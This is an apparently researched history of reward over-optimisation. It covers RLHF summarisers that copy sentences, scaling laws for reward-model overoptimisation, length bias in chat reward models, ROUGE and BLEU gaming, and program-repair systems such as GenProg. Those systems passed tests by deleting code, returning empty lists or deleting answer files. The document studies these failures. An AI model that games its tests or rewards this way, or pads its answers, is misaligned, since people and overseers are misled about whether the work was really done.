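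The online summariser's problem was that it had become what the paper calls a "smart copier", lifting whole sentences from the source and skipping introductory remarks. It copied entire sentences 71 percent of the time on TL;DR and 98 percent on news. Labellers preferred its output to summaries written by people in 96 percent of cases on TL;DR and 84 percent on news, but they liked it less than the first three sentences of the source.

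The labellers' preference for copied text was partly reasonable. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries per model from each dataset, 26 and 29 of the copying model's summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained on human-written summaries. But accuracy does not explain why labellers preferred copies to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked mainly for copying because it was quick.

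Like the false grasp, the copying showed that people had rewarded something other than what the researchers wanted. Collecting fresh labels during training, the remedy used for Atari games, did not solve this problem and may have made it worse. Because the labels were needed before the training run ended, the researchers had little time to check their quality and often discovered bad labelling only afterwards.

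### The people who carried the method

Knowledge of these failures could reach language model research through people as well as published papers, because four of the eight people behind the GPT-2 work had already worked on learned rewards in Atari. Tom Brown, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2017 paper, and Geoffrey Irving and Amodei co-wrote the 2018 one. Jack Clark and Victoria Krakovna, whose work on recording exploits came up earlier, read drafts of the 2017 paper. When it announced the first results, DeepMind (2017) named feedback in natural language as a possible next step.

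Christiano and colleagues say that their 2017 RLHF algorithm follows the basic approach of Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, who had worked on learning from human preferences in much simpler problems since 2011. Schoenauer also co-wrote the 1999 paper about evolution as a debugger of fitness functions, one of the few early published warnings about exploited scores. The 2017 paper cites the work on preferences but not the 1999 paper.

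This case offers little support for the claim that divided communities caused a delay. The GPT-2 experiments came two years after the Pong result, and GPT-2 itself appeared only in 2019. When the Pong researchers moved to language, they compared a fixed reward model with a refreshed one in their first paper. Text generation researchers were also working on learned rewards. Ziegler and colleagues cite 2018 work in which Julia Kreutzer and co-workers learned rewards for translation from human ratings, and a simultaneous 2019 study in which Florian Böhm and co-workers did the same for summaries.

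The same kind of failure recurred even though the projects shared authors. Three of the people who reported the smart copiers had co-written the 2017 paper and belonged to the team that reported the false grasp. They knew that appearances could fool evaluators, but the earlier fix, white lines in the simulated scene, has no obvious equivalent for a summary.

### How quality rises and then falls

By 2022 researchers had often seen over-optimisation in language models but seldom measured it. That April, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split their preference data in half and fitted a reward model to each half. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the reward model used for training stopped carrying over to the other one, a result that Lambert reproduces.

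In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of the problem. Collecting accurate human ratings throughout many training runs would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used most of them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold reward. Like the game score in the Atari experiments, the gold reward served as the true objective, which the researchers could measure but the policy did not receive.

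If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting model, the gain in gold reward from reinforcement learning follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement as d grows. This β is unrelated to the coefficient in the KL penalty. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks where log d = α/β − 1 = 1.5, or d ≈ 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20. Past that point the proxy score keeps rising while the gold reward falls, and by d = 12 almost none of the gain remains.

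Gao and colleagues also calculated that collecting new labels and fitting a new reward model for each of k equal stages should add βd log k over the same total distance. The table applies this formula to the invented values.

| Distance d | KL divergence | Gain, one fixed reward model | Gain, reward model retrained halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
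| 12 | 144 | 0.1 | 3.4 |

Retraining helps most where a fixed reward model does worst, which agrees with the Atari results. However, the formula overestimates the gain because it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances simply add up. Under those assumptions, the best possible gain would grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail at some point, and they did not test it with repeated rounds.

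In the same experiments, larger proxy reward models and more labels delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less than a smaller one, but the reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy score that a policy reached at a given distance from the initial policy, but did not measurably raise the gold reward there. It limited how far the policy moved, much like stopping the training early. Lambert describes the penalty more favourably, as reducing over-optimisation at a given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that their finding may depend on their training settings, so the disagreement remains open.

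### Four versions of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues explain the shape of their curves using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of the causes of this effect.

- **Regressional.** The proxy equals true quality plus random noise, so selecting high scores also selects lucky noise. If both follow bell curves with an average of zero, the expected true quality of an output with proxy score s is s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, half of any apparent gain is real.
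- **Extremal.** A relationship that held in the training data fails outside it. Longer answers may be better up to a point, for example, and a reward model that has seen only that range will go on rewarding length.
- **Causal.** A feature goes along with quality without producing it. If well-informed writers tend to write more, padding an answer adds words but no information.
- **Adversarial.** The policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models too weak for this and warned that their laws might fail for stronger ones.

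Regressional error alone cannot make quality fall, because a fixed share of every gain is real. Gao and colleagues attribute the measured decline mainly to extremal error. That fits the frozen Atari models, whose scores were reasonable on familiar play but badly wrong elsewhere. It also explains why retraining helps only partly. New labels bring the policy's current outputs back into the range covered by the reward model's training data, but they do not reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from noise.

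None of these experiments could reproduce the false grasp or the smart copiers, because a reward model defined what people really wanted and the labels could never differ from it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and give the hand as their example. Their curves measure the error between the labels and the proxy, and any error between the labels and human intentions is additional.

### The 2026 revision

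Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for it. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one. They imagine a large set of possible answers whose true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence allowed and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, they prove that no policy can gain more than

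σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The data limit arises because each comparison involves two answers, so M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M answers, and even the best of that many random draws lies only a few standard deviations above average. With p = 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the limit on quality from about 4.5 standard deviations to 4.9, an increase of 11 percent. The formula also implies that the divergence allowed in training should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller allowance wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

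The predicted pattern fitted the experimental results closely, with R² between 97 and 99 percent. The experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They optimised by picking the best of many sampled answers or by reweighting answers according to their scores, so they are less direct evidence about reinforcement learning.

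The proof also assumes that researchers choose which answers to compare without knowing anything about their quality, as when labels are collected in advance. In online labelling, earlier labels shape the policy and the policy generates the next pairs, so the comparisons concentrate on answers that already look good. The discouraging return on extra data therefore applies to fixed datasets, and the proof does not establish how much more a dataset updated during training could achieve.

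### Which recipes refreshed the reward model

Although the 2017 paper had recommended continuous feedback, the best-known language model recipe did without it.

| Work | Year | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | Retrained throughout; fixed in one test |
| Ibarz and colleagues | 2018 | Retrained throughout; fixed in one test |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | Both versions compared |
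| OpenAI's later work on summaries | 2020 | New labels between runs, fixed within each run |
| InstructGPT, the model for ChatGPT's training | 2022 | Trained once before reinforcement learning, in the standard account |
| Anthropic's early assistant | 2022 | Periodically retrained on fresh feedback |

OpenAI deliberately moved away from continuous labelling. Ziegler and colleagues explain that their online system needed labelling, reward modelling and reinforcement learning to run at once, so a fault in one stopped all three. They also found the system hard to debug and label quality difficult to control. They planned to work in batches instead: collect labels, fit a reward model, train the policy with the reward model frozen, then collect labels on the new policy. They cite a 2016 dialogue study by Jiwei Li and co-workers, which had found in simulation that batches worked about as well as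 continuous updates, so a lesson from text generation helped persuade OpenAI to relax a lesson from Atari.

The next project followed the plan and focused on the labels. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a newsletter summary of the 2020 work, lists data quality first among the changes, with a few hired contractors replacing crowd workers. This was a reasonable trade-off, since poor labels had produced the smart copiers. It addressed errors in judgement but made errors in the reward model slower to correct.

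Developers have since moved towards repeated rounds of training. Meta documented five rounds for Llama 2 in 2023, and Lambert reports that by 2026 leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many. Learned reward models also play a smaller part than before in openly documented recipes. DeepSeek's R1 used them mainly in a final mixed stage, after extensive training with verifiable rewards. Several recipes from 2026 train separate specialist models and then combine their skills in a single model. The usual compromise is probably to collect labels in batches and keep the reward model fixed within each round. Public documentation is not enough to confirm this, because the companies with the most advanced models do not publish full details and a new round of training need not include a new reward model.

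### Ensembles and pessimism

Another way to limit exploitation is to give lower rewards to unfamiliar outputs. An ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately on slightly different samples of the data, can help identify them, because the models tend to agree on familiar material and disagree elsewhere. Suppose three models score one answer 5, 5 and 5, and another 9, 8 and 1. The second answer has the higher average, 6 to 5, but under a pessimistic rule that counts only the lowest score, the first wins 5 to 1. This rule limits exploitation because a policy that exploits an error in one model will rarely get high scores from all of them.

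In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble of three reward models. They averaged the models' scores and used the disagreement between them to decide which clips people should compare. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues stopped using an ensemble to choose clips because it did no better than random selection and slowed the updates. Neither paper used disagreement to lower the reward.

Offline reinforcement learning, the later name for batch learning from a fixed record, had good reason to develop pessimism, because an agent that cannot try an action cannot discover that it has overestimated the action's value. Researchers in that field had pessimistic methods by about 2020. The counterparts for human preferences that Aouad and colleagues list date from 2023 to 2025. Banghua Zhu and co-workers proved in 2023 that a policy trained on the ordinary best-fitting reward can fail where a pessimistic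 version succeeds, provided the data cover the right cases. Studies of reward model ensembles by Jacob Eisenstein, Thomas Coste and their co-workers appeared at about the same time.

These dates put the gap at about three years, the longest in the history of learned rewards, but it is only a weak case of late transfer. OpenAI had adopted the KL penalty from batch reinforcement learning in 2019. The penalty is a crude form of pessimism because it penalizes every departure from familiar text, however certain the reward model is. Language model developers therefore had a simple substitute before the more refined methods existed. According to Lambert, the KL penalty is still the most popular restraint in RLHF in 2026, and most alternatives disappear from one generation of models to the next. Knowing about pessimism sooner would probably have changed little in common practice.

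### Whom the 2022 study cites

Gao and colleagues cite work from well beyond language models, including the evolutionary anecdotes of Lehman and colleagues and the DeepMind post by Krakovna and colleagues, as examples of the wider problem of specification gaming. They also cite the Atari paper by Ibarz and colleagues, but as a source for the RLHF method. They do not mention that the frozen reward models of 2018 had already produced the same pattern, with the proxy reward rising while the true reward fell.

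The related work section of OpenAI's main study of over-optimisation, from 2022, mentions no study of reinforcement learning on automatic measures of translation or summary quality, such as BLEU and ROUGE, although these are also proxies for what readers want. OpenAI's researchers already knew the results of such studies in 2019. The company's GPT-2 paper from that year cites several of them, and quotes a 2017 warning by Romain Paulus and co-workers that optimising ROUGE alone can harm quality. The 2022 related work section also leaves out the GPT-2 paper, though the study's acknowledgements thank Jeff Wu, who co-wrote that paper.

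## Text quality metrics and answer length

Researchers in translation and summarisation were training models on automatic scores by 2015, several years before OpenAI trained GPT-2 on human preferences. The best-known scores, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words that a model's text shares with a reference written by a person. They require very little computation, but they don't measure meaning.

BLEU, a translation metric from 2002, measures precision, the share of the output's words and two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference. Precision alone would favour a very short output made of words likely to be in the reference, so BLEU lowers the score of any output shorter than its reference. ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin developed for summaries, originally measured recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the output. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts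 pairs of consecutive words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Many later papers report F1, which balances recall against precision.

Suppose the reference summary of a news story is "The council rejected the plan to close the library." The table shows how three invented summaries score against it.

| Summary | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | BLEU |
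|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors voted to keep the library open. | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0 |
| The council approved the plan to close the library. | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| On Tuesday the council rejected the plan to close the library, and the meeting, which began late, also covered parking, bins and the date of the next meeting. | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

The accurate paraphrase scores lowest on every measure. The summary that reverses the council's decision scores highest on F1 and BLEU because it gets eight of nine words right. The rambling summary has perfect recall because recall does not penalize extra words. A model trained on one of these scores could therefore learn to imitate the wording of references without preserving their meaning, or to pad its summaries.

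### Training on the score

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), at the software company Salesforce, tested ROUGE as a reward in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. They first trained a summariser on news articles with human-written summaries. They then continued training with ROUGE-L as the reward, either alone or mixed with the original objective of predicting the human summary word by word. For 100 test articles, five raters scored each summary from 1 to 10.

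| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human summaries only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only in the second stage | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both objectives mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on the reward had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the least readable output. Its summary of a story about a motor race scored 50, while the model trained only on human summaries scored about 42. Yet the higher-scoring summary ended in fragments such as "To lead 2,000 laps", "In" and "And". Training on both the reward and the original objective fixed the problem by keeping the model close to ordinary language, much as the KL penalty later did for GPT-2.

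Paulus and colleagues had anticipated this result and wrote that it is possible to "game" such metrics. But their abstract reports the unreadable model's ROUGE-1 score of 41.16, and the next sentence cites human ratings of the mixed model to show that "our model" writes better summaries. Someone who read only the abstract would have concluded that the model with the higher score also wrote the better summaries, which is the opposite of the paper's most useful finding.

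Google's translation team had already seen a milder mismatch between BLEU and human ratings. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), by Yonghui Wu and co-workers, describes using reinforcement learning to raise BLEU, which went from 40.35 to 41.16 for a combination of eight English-to-French models. When raters compared translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6, the average went from 4.46 to 4.44, which is no evidence of harm. The researchers considered that the sample might be too small, or the gain in BLEU too slight for people to notice, but they took seriously the possibility that higher BLEU did not mean better translations. Because of that possibility, they left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's own translation data.

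In translation, it was not even clear that the reward caused the gains. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, pointed out that a translation model mostly samples words to which it already assigns high probability, so training tends to make those words more likely even when a better word is ranked lower. In simulations with a vocabulary of about 30,000 items, the correct word became the top choice within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. When a real system's first choice was wrong, the correct word was outside the top three about half the time. The top words gained probability even when every word earned the same reward, so Choshen and colleagues suspected that some published improvements came from this effect and had little to do with BLEU.

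Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied with experiments on a harder case, in which a model trained on one kind of text was adapted to another. A constant reward concentrated the model's probability on fewer choices more than any other setting did, but left BLEU unchanged at 20.35. Informative rewards raised it to between about 21.6 and 27.1, depending on the method. When the model had already been trained on the kind of text being tested, gains were about half a point, which may explain the earlier result. The experiments are convincing evidence that training responds to the reward, but they cannot settle whether the translations improved, because BLEU was both the reward and the measure of success.

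The exchange also helps explain why exploitation in translation stayed mild. Training can only reinforce a flaw that appears in the model's samples, and a weak training signal uncovers few flaws in a model that already strongly favours certain outputs. Length is easier to exploit. Any model that writes open-ended answers produces some long ones and some short ones, so a reward that favours long answers can reinforce them from the first step.

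### Why summaries had a fixed length

In an early example from 2017, Paulus and colleagues tried training a summariser with ROUGE-2 as the reward instead of ROUGE-L. The summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off mid-sentence. The researchers reported this in one sentence and used ROUGE-L, which worked.

Earlier researchers in summarisation rarely faced the problem because they fixed the length in advance. *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* (Sun, Shapira and colleagues, 2019) reports that the most cited work on news summaries between 2000 and 2015 compared systems at the same length. The practice probably followed the Document Understanding Conference, a yearly competition run by the US standards institute NIST, or a 1999 paper that recommended summaries of 85 to 90 words.

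NIST justified the competition's 2004 length limits by imagining an application with a fixed amount of space. Its staff cut any summary at the limit, 75 bytes for very short summaries and 665 for short ones, and gave no credit for stopping early. NIST's *DUC 2005 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures* sets the same rule at 250 words. In 2004 the competition also adopted ROUGE, which *An Introduction to DUC-2004* describes as "recall-oriented", and the scoring program cut summaries and references to the same number of bytes. Whatever its original purpose, the limit stopped summaries from gaining recall by running long, as the rambling council summary does.

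Researchers working on sentence compression, the task of shortening a single sentence, argued for controlling length specifically because of this bias. In 2011 Napoles, Van Durme and Callison-Burch, in *Evaluating sentence compression*, shortened 250 sentences by varying amounts and asked people to rate the results for meaning and grammar. Both ratings fell steadily as the sentences got shorter. A difference of five percentage points in the share of words kept could change a rating by 0.1 on a five-point scale, enough to decide many published comparisons.

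Napoles and colleagues then repeated one such comparison at matched lengths. Originally, a system that kept 78 percent of the words scored 3.76 for meaning, while a rival that kept 69 percent scored 3.50. When both kept about 64 percent, the rival led by 3.94 to 3.83. That difference was not statistically significant, but the first system had lost its advantage. They proposed that one system should count as better than another only if it does better at the same length, or at least as well with shorter output. The bias was in the human ratings, so replacing ROUGE with human raters would not have removed it.

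Summarisation researchers stopped fixing the length of summaries around 2015, when they began using neural networks that set the length themselves. One influential paper switched from recall to F1 on the grounds that F1 can penalise long summaries, and most others followed without further discussion. Sun and colleagues tested that assumption on 16 systems whose summaries averaged 43 to 85 words, and found that F1 rises steeply with length in that range. A program that picked sentences at random scored five points higher with 85-word summaries than with 43-word ones, a larger difference than many that papers had reported as progress. F1 starts to fall only when summaries exceed about 100 words, and few systems wrote that much.

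Newer metrics that compare texts by the similarity of their numerical representations, instead of by shared words, also rose with length up to about 100 words. In a small test with human raters, the correlation between a system's average output length and its rating for informativeness was 0.96. Sun and colleagues suggested dividing each score by the score of random sentences with the same total length. With that correction, a standard method limited to 50 words overtook the same method limited to 70.

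Developers could exploit the bias without reinforcement learning by tuning the program that picks a model's final wording. *Global-aware Beam Search for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2020) reports that the usual search method had to lengthen summaries on three datasets to get higher ROUGE scores, which made the text "more bloated". On one set of news articles, the method's summaries averaged 82 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 68 for the reference summaries.

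A single community therefore learned a lesson about length, dropped the safeguard when its tools changed, and had to learn the lesson again.

### Length as the reward for chat models

OpenAI's first experiments on summaries kept them within a narrow range of lengths, which left little room for padding. Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers only summaries that ended between 55 and 75 tokens, and during training gave a fixed penalty to any summary without a line break in that range. The company's 2020 work on summaries allowed length to vary more. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports that length was a significant confounder in the 2020 work, so the researchers reported results corrected for length. In the books project, labellers had to judge how well each summary used an imagined word budget of its own, and length then made no significant difference to the ratings.

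Unlike summaries, answers to general questions have no natural target length. As preference training spread from summaries to chat, answers grew longer, and several papers noted the change. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) made the first thorough study of the cause. They wrote that previous work had "largely dismissed it as an artifact of PPO", the reinforcement learning algorithm most RLHF projects then used. This is a little unfair to the 2020 summary project, which they list as an example even though it had corrected for length.

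The experiments used 7-billion-parameter Llama models trained on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions. Stack's preferences are inferred from votes on answers to technical questions. In RLCD, a model wrote both answers in each pair, one from a prompt that asked for a good response and one from a prompt that asked for a bad one.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
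|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before reinforcement learning, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Wins against the starting model, longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

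To separate the effect of length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared the reward before and after training within each group. Suppose short answers always score 0 and long ones always score 1, and training raises the share of long answers from 20 to 80 percent. The average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8, although the reward for answers of a given length hasn't changed. The method would attribute none of this gain to improvements other than length, compared with 2 percent of the gain for WebGPT.

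That figure is somewhat uncertain because the trained model's answers had grown so long that few groups contained answers from both before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept lengths closer together, the share was 15 percent, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

The length-only reward is the more surprising experiment. In place of the reward model, the researchers used

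R = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

which is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens. They set L at 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A formula that ignores every word of the answer did nearly as well as a neural network trained on thousands of judgements, with 56 percent wins against 58 on WebGPT, and came out a point ahead on the other two.

The judge's preferences depended on more than length. On WebGPT, the length-only model averaged 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens but only 48 percent wins, so training on length had changed something besides length. The researchers guess that the KL penalty ruled out padding by repetition, so the model filled the space with more detailed description. Without the penalty, wins on WebGPT fell to 53 percent.

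The judge, a set of 12 simulated annotators running on OpenAI's models, was also imperfect. It compared answers to 500 prompts per task, and the researchers warn that it may have a length bias of its own. If the reward model and the judge both favour long answers, the judge's scores will show improvements that readers would not notice. The study therefore shows that the proxy reward depended heavily on length, but not that people were worse off with the longer answers, some of which were no doubt more informative.

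The reward model had a stronger length bias than the labels it was trained on. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the WebGPT labels 56 percent of the time, barely better than chance, yet the correlation between the reward model's scores and length was 0.72. For most pairs, the reward model learned little and gave the two answers almost the same score. The pairs on which it was confident were mostly those where length clearly favored one answer. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher.

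Attempts to correct this length bias had mixed results. Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. This worked well on Stack, where answers shrank to 148 tokens, below the starting length, and beat those of the standard method 57 percent of the time. On WebGPT the reward model's accuracy dropped to 53 percent, close to chance, and on RLCD the correlation between reward and length barely changed. Subtracting a penalty for long answers stopped the reward from rising on two of the three datasets. Tripling the KL penalty shortened WebGPT answers to 120 tokens, but they won only 45 percent of comparisons with the standard method.

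### Which older studies they cite

*A Long Way to Go* cites none of the older metric studies described above, including the 2017 work on unreadable summaries, Google's work on translation ratings, the 2011 compression study and the 2019 work on summary length. It does cite a 2018 paper on translations that came out too short and several papers on controlling a model's output length. It says that earlier reinforcement learning in language processing did not use rewards based on preferences and faced "different issues". The GPT-2 paper had cited several exceptions in 2019, along with papers that used BLEU and ROUGE as rewards.

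The people involved had links to the earlier summarisation research, which makes it hard to believe that the lesson failed to reach them, as the list alone would suggest. At least Greg Durrett, the senior author, knew about controlling for length, because he had published a summariser in 2016 and evaluated it with summaries cut to the length of the reference. Paulus and colleagues adopted the same procedure so that they could compare their system with his. Jiacheng Xu, the second author, worked at Salesforce, where the 2017 experiment took place. The first author of one of the RLHF papers they list as reporting longer answers is Simeng Sun, apparently the same Simeng Sun who led the 2019 study of summary length.

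OpenAI published the WebGPT data in 2021 and the analysis followed in 2023, so any delay lasted two years at most. It would also have been within a single community, with some of the same researchers involved in both the earlier and later work. The 2011 rule of comparing systems at equal length would have exposed the problem in the first long-answer experiments with almost no extra work.

### Whether a learned reward is a different case

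One could argue that reward models differ so much from ROUGE that later researchers had little to learn from the old results, and this is partly right. ROUGE only matched words, so it gave full credit to fragments such as "To lead 2,000 laps", which a network trained on human choices would probably mark down. Fixed scores can also miss real improvements. In *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases*, Freitag, Caswell and Roy (2019) trained a model to make machine translations sound more natural and found that BLEU dropped while people's ratings rose.

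Replacing BLEU with a learned score as the reward gave a similar result. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) describes training translation models on BLEURT, a neural network that predicts how people would rate a translation. BLEU fell from 28.8 to 20.8 for Japanese-to-English translation. Human judges found that the new models left out less of the original meaning, but results for overall adequacy were uneven. The comparison used only 50 translation tasks per pair of models, so it supports the claim that a learned reward avoids some of BLEU's errors, but does not show that such a reward is safe to train on.

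The reply holds for garbled text but not for length. People rated longer compressions higher in 2011 and longer summaries higher in 2019, and ROUGE played no part in either result. A reward model trained on such ratings learns the same preference, and the WebGPT results show that it can exaggerate it. The diagnostic method also carried over, since comparing rewards within groups of equal length is another form of the 2011 rule.

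The old remedies were less easily applied to chat models, because BLEU's penalty for short output and NIST's cut-off both need a target length, and nobody can say in advance how long a good answer to an arbitrary question should be. Knowing about the earlier work would have helped chat developers identify the problem quickly, but they would still have had no ready solution.

### Length control since 2023

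Evaluators corrected their scores for length before developers had a reliable way to correct the reward. AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a language model picks the better of two answers, added a length-controlled score in 2024. The score uses a statistical model, fit to the judge's choices, to estimate which system would win if both wrote answers of the same length. Sun and colleagues had proposed a similar correction for ROUGE.

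The question became harder with reasoning models, since a longer chain of working often does lead to a better answer. But some of the extra length came from the algorithm. The original form of GRPO divides the credit or blame for an answer by its number of tokens. A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer becomes 0.01 per token if the answer has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 if it has 1,000, so training favors longer wrong answers over shorter ones. Zichen Liu and co-workers pointed this out in March 2025 and removed the division.

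Automatic scores for summaries are still sensitive to length. *Considering Length Diversity in Retrieval-Augmented Summarization* (2025) reports that GPT-4-turbo matched the length of the example summaries it was given. Its ROUGE-1 score was 70.1 with five-word examples, 75.5 with ten-word examples and 67.7 with twenty-word examples.

The bias in preference training has probably persisted into 2026 too. Correcting a benchmark removes the incentive to pad answers to rank higher, and correcting an algorithm stops it from rewarding length by accident. But neither changes the preference labels, and people still tend to prefer the fuller of two answers. Outsiders cannot easily determine how much this affects the leading commercial models.

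## Test suites as rewards, from program repair to coding models

Code seems to offer a safer reward than prose because a computer can run it and compare the result with a known answer. Software engineers relied on such checks for years before anyone used them to train a large language model. Automatic program repair systems fix bugs in other programs, and most accept a change once it passes every available test.

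### How a repair program searches

GenProg, the best-known early repair system, uses the evolutionary methods behind Krcah's falling creatures. The user supplies a faulty program and a set of tests. Some of the tests pass and record behaviour worth keeping, and at least one fails because of the bug. Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, explain the search:

1. GenProg runs the tests and gives priority to code that runs only when a test fails, since the fault probably lies there.
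2. It creates a population of random patches. Each one deletes code at a suspicious place or copies in code from elsewhere in the same program, where the programmer may have written the same logic correctly.
3. It applies each patch, runs the tests and calculates a score.
4. It favours high-scoring patches, combines and mutates them, and repeats until one passes every test or time runs out.

The score is a weighted count,

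fitness = w₁ × (passing tests that still pass) + w₂ × (failing tests that now pass).

Suppose an online shop crashes when a customer types a discount code containing an apostrophe. Its software passes four tests of orders without a discount code and fails a fifth, which checks only that an order with an apostrophe in its code goes through. A programmer would make the software handle apostrophes. Deleting the whole discount routine would also make it pass all five tests, but no customer would get a discount. A random search for a fix would probably find the deletion first because it takes a single edit.

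Training a coding model with verifiable rewards uses the same proxy as GenProg, which is whether the code passes its tests. A patch that deletes the discount routine therefore gets the highest score in both cases. GenProg keeps the winning patch and discards everything else, while training makes the model write similar patches more often.

GenProg found stranger loopholes than this. Two of its creators, Stephanie Forrest and Westley Weimer, contributed to Lehman and colleagues' 2018 collection of anecdotes. In one experiment, the tests for a faulty sorting program checked whether the output was in order. GenProg exploited a gap in these tests by making the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared the output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate disabled this check by deleting the files, and the scoring program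 then gave full marks to that candidate and all its rivals. When researchers limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none. In each case the researchers eventually closed the loophole and got working repairs.

### Plausible patches and a program that only deletes

The anecdotes might have been rare accidents in a successful field. In 2012 GenProg's developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs, and two later systems, RSRepair and AE, had similar success on the same bugs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked the published patches. They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the right output on every test, and correct if the patch removed the defect.

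| System | Bugs reported as repaired | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali, which only removes functionality | – | 27 | 3 |

Most of the reported repairs did not even pass the tests. Some test scripts checked only the exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes, with 0 meaning success. A patched program could print nonsense and still pass if it returned 0. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, November 2026), an audit of evidence from early repair systems to coding agents, describes another weakness in the same setup. When the faulty program was the PHP interpreter, the patched interpreter helped determine whether its own tests passed.

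Almost all the plausible patches removed something. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or making a function return early. Some deleted security checks and opened new vulnerabilities. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only delete code, force a condition to be always true or always false, or insert an early return. It did at least as well as the three more sophisticated systems. Kali served the same purpose as the length-only reward that Singhal and colleagues later used on chat models. Both tested whether a method that ignores the real task could match the leading ones, which would mean the score is a poor measure of performance on the task.

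Qi and colleagues also wrote tests that exposed the bad patches, and when they ran GenProg again with the stronger suites, it found no patches. Better tests had removed the false successes, but GenProg could rarely construct a real fix from the edits available to it. A later system, SPR, could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could have built only 3 of those patches. The score also gave little guidance, because most bugs had a single failing test. The broken program already passed all the others, so no partial fix could score higher.

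Fan Long and Martin Rinard, two of the four researchers, had built SPR and stood to gain from a poor result for GenProg. But the team published a test that exposes each incorrect patch, so other researchers could check the central finding.

### Student programs and a second set of tests

Smith and colleagues presented their study less than two months later, at another software engineering conference. Their team included Claire Le Goues, one of GenProg's creators. They wanted to know how well patches work beyond the tests that guided the search. Measuring this requires programs with two thorough, independent sets of tests.

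They found such programs in a first-year course at the University of California, Davis. About 200 students had written six small programs, for tasks such as finding the median of three numbers, and the course system had stored every version they submitted. These versions included 998 faulty programs that the students later fixed. The instructor had written one set of tests from the assignment's requirements. The researchers created a second set, mostly by machine, to exercise every branch of the instructor's own solution. They gave a repair system one set and scored its patches on the other.

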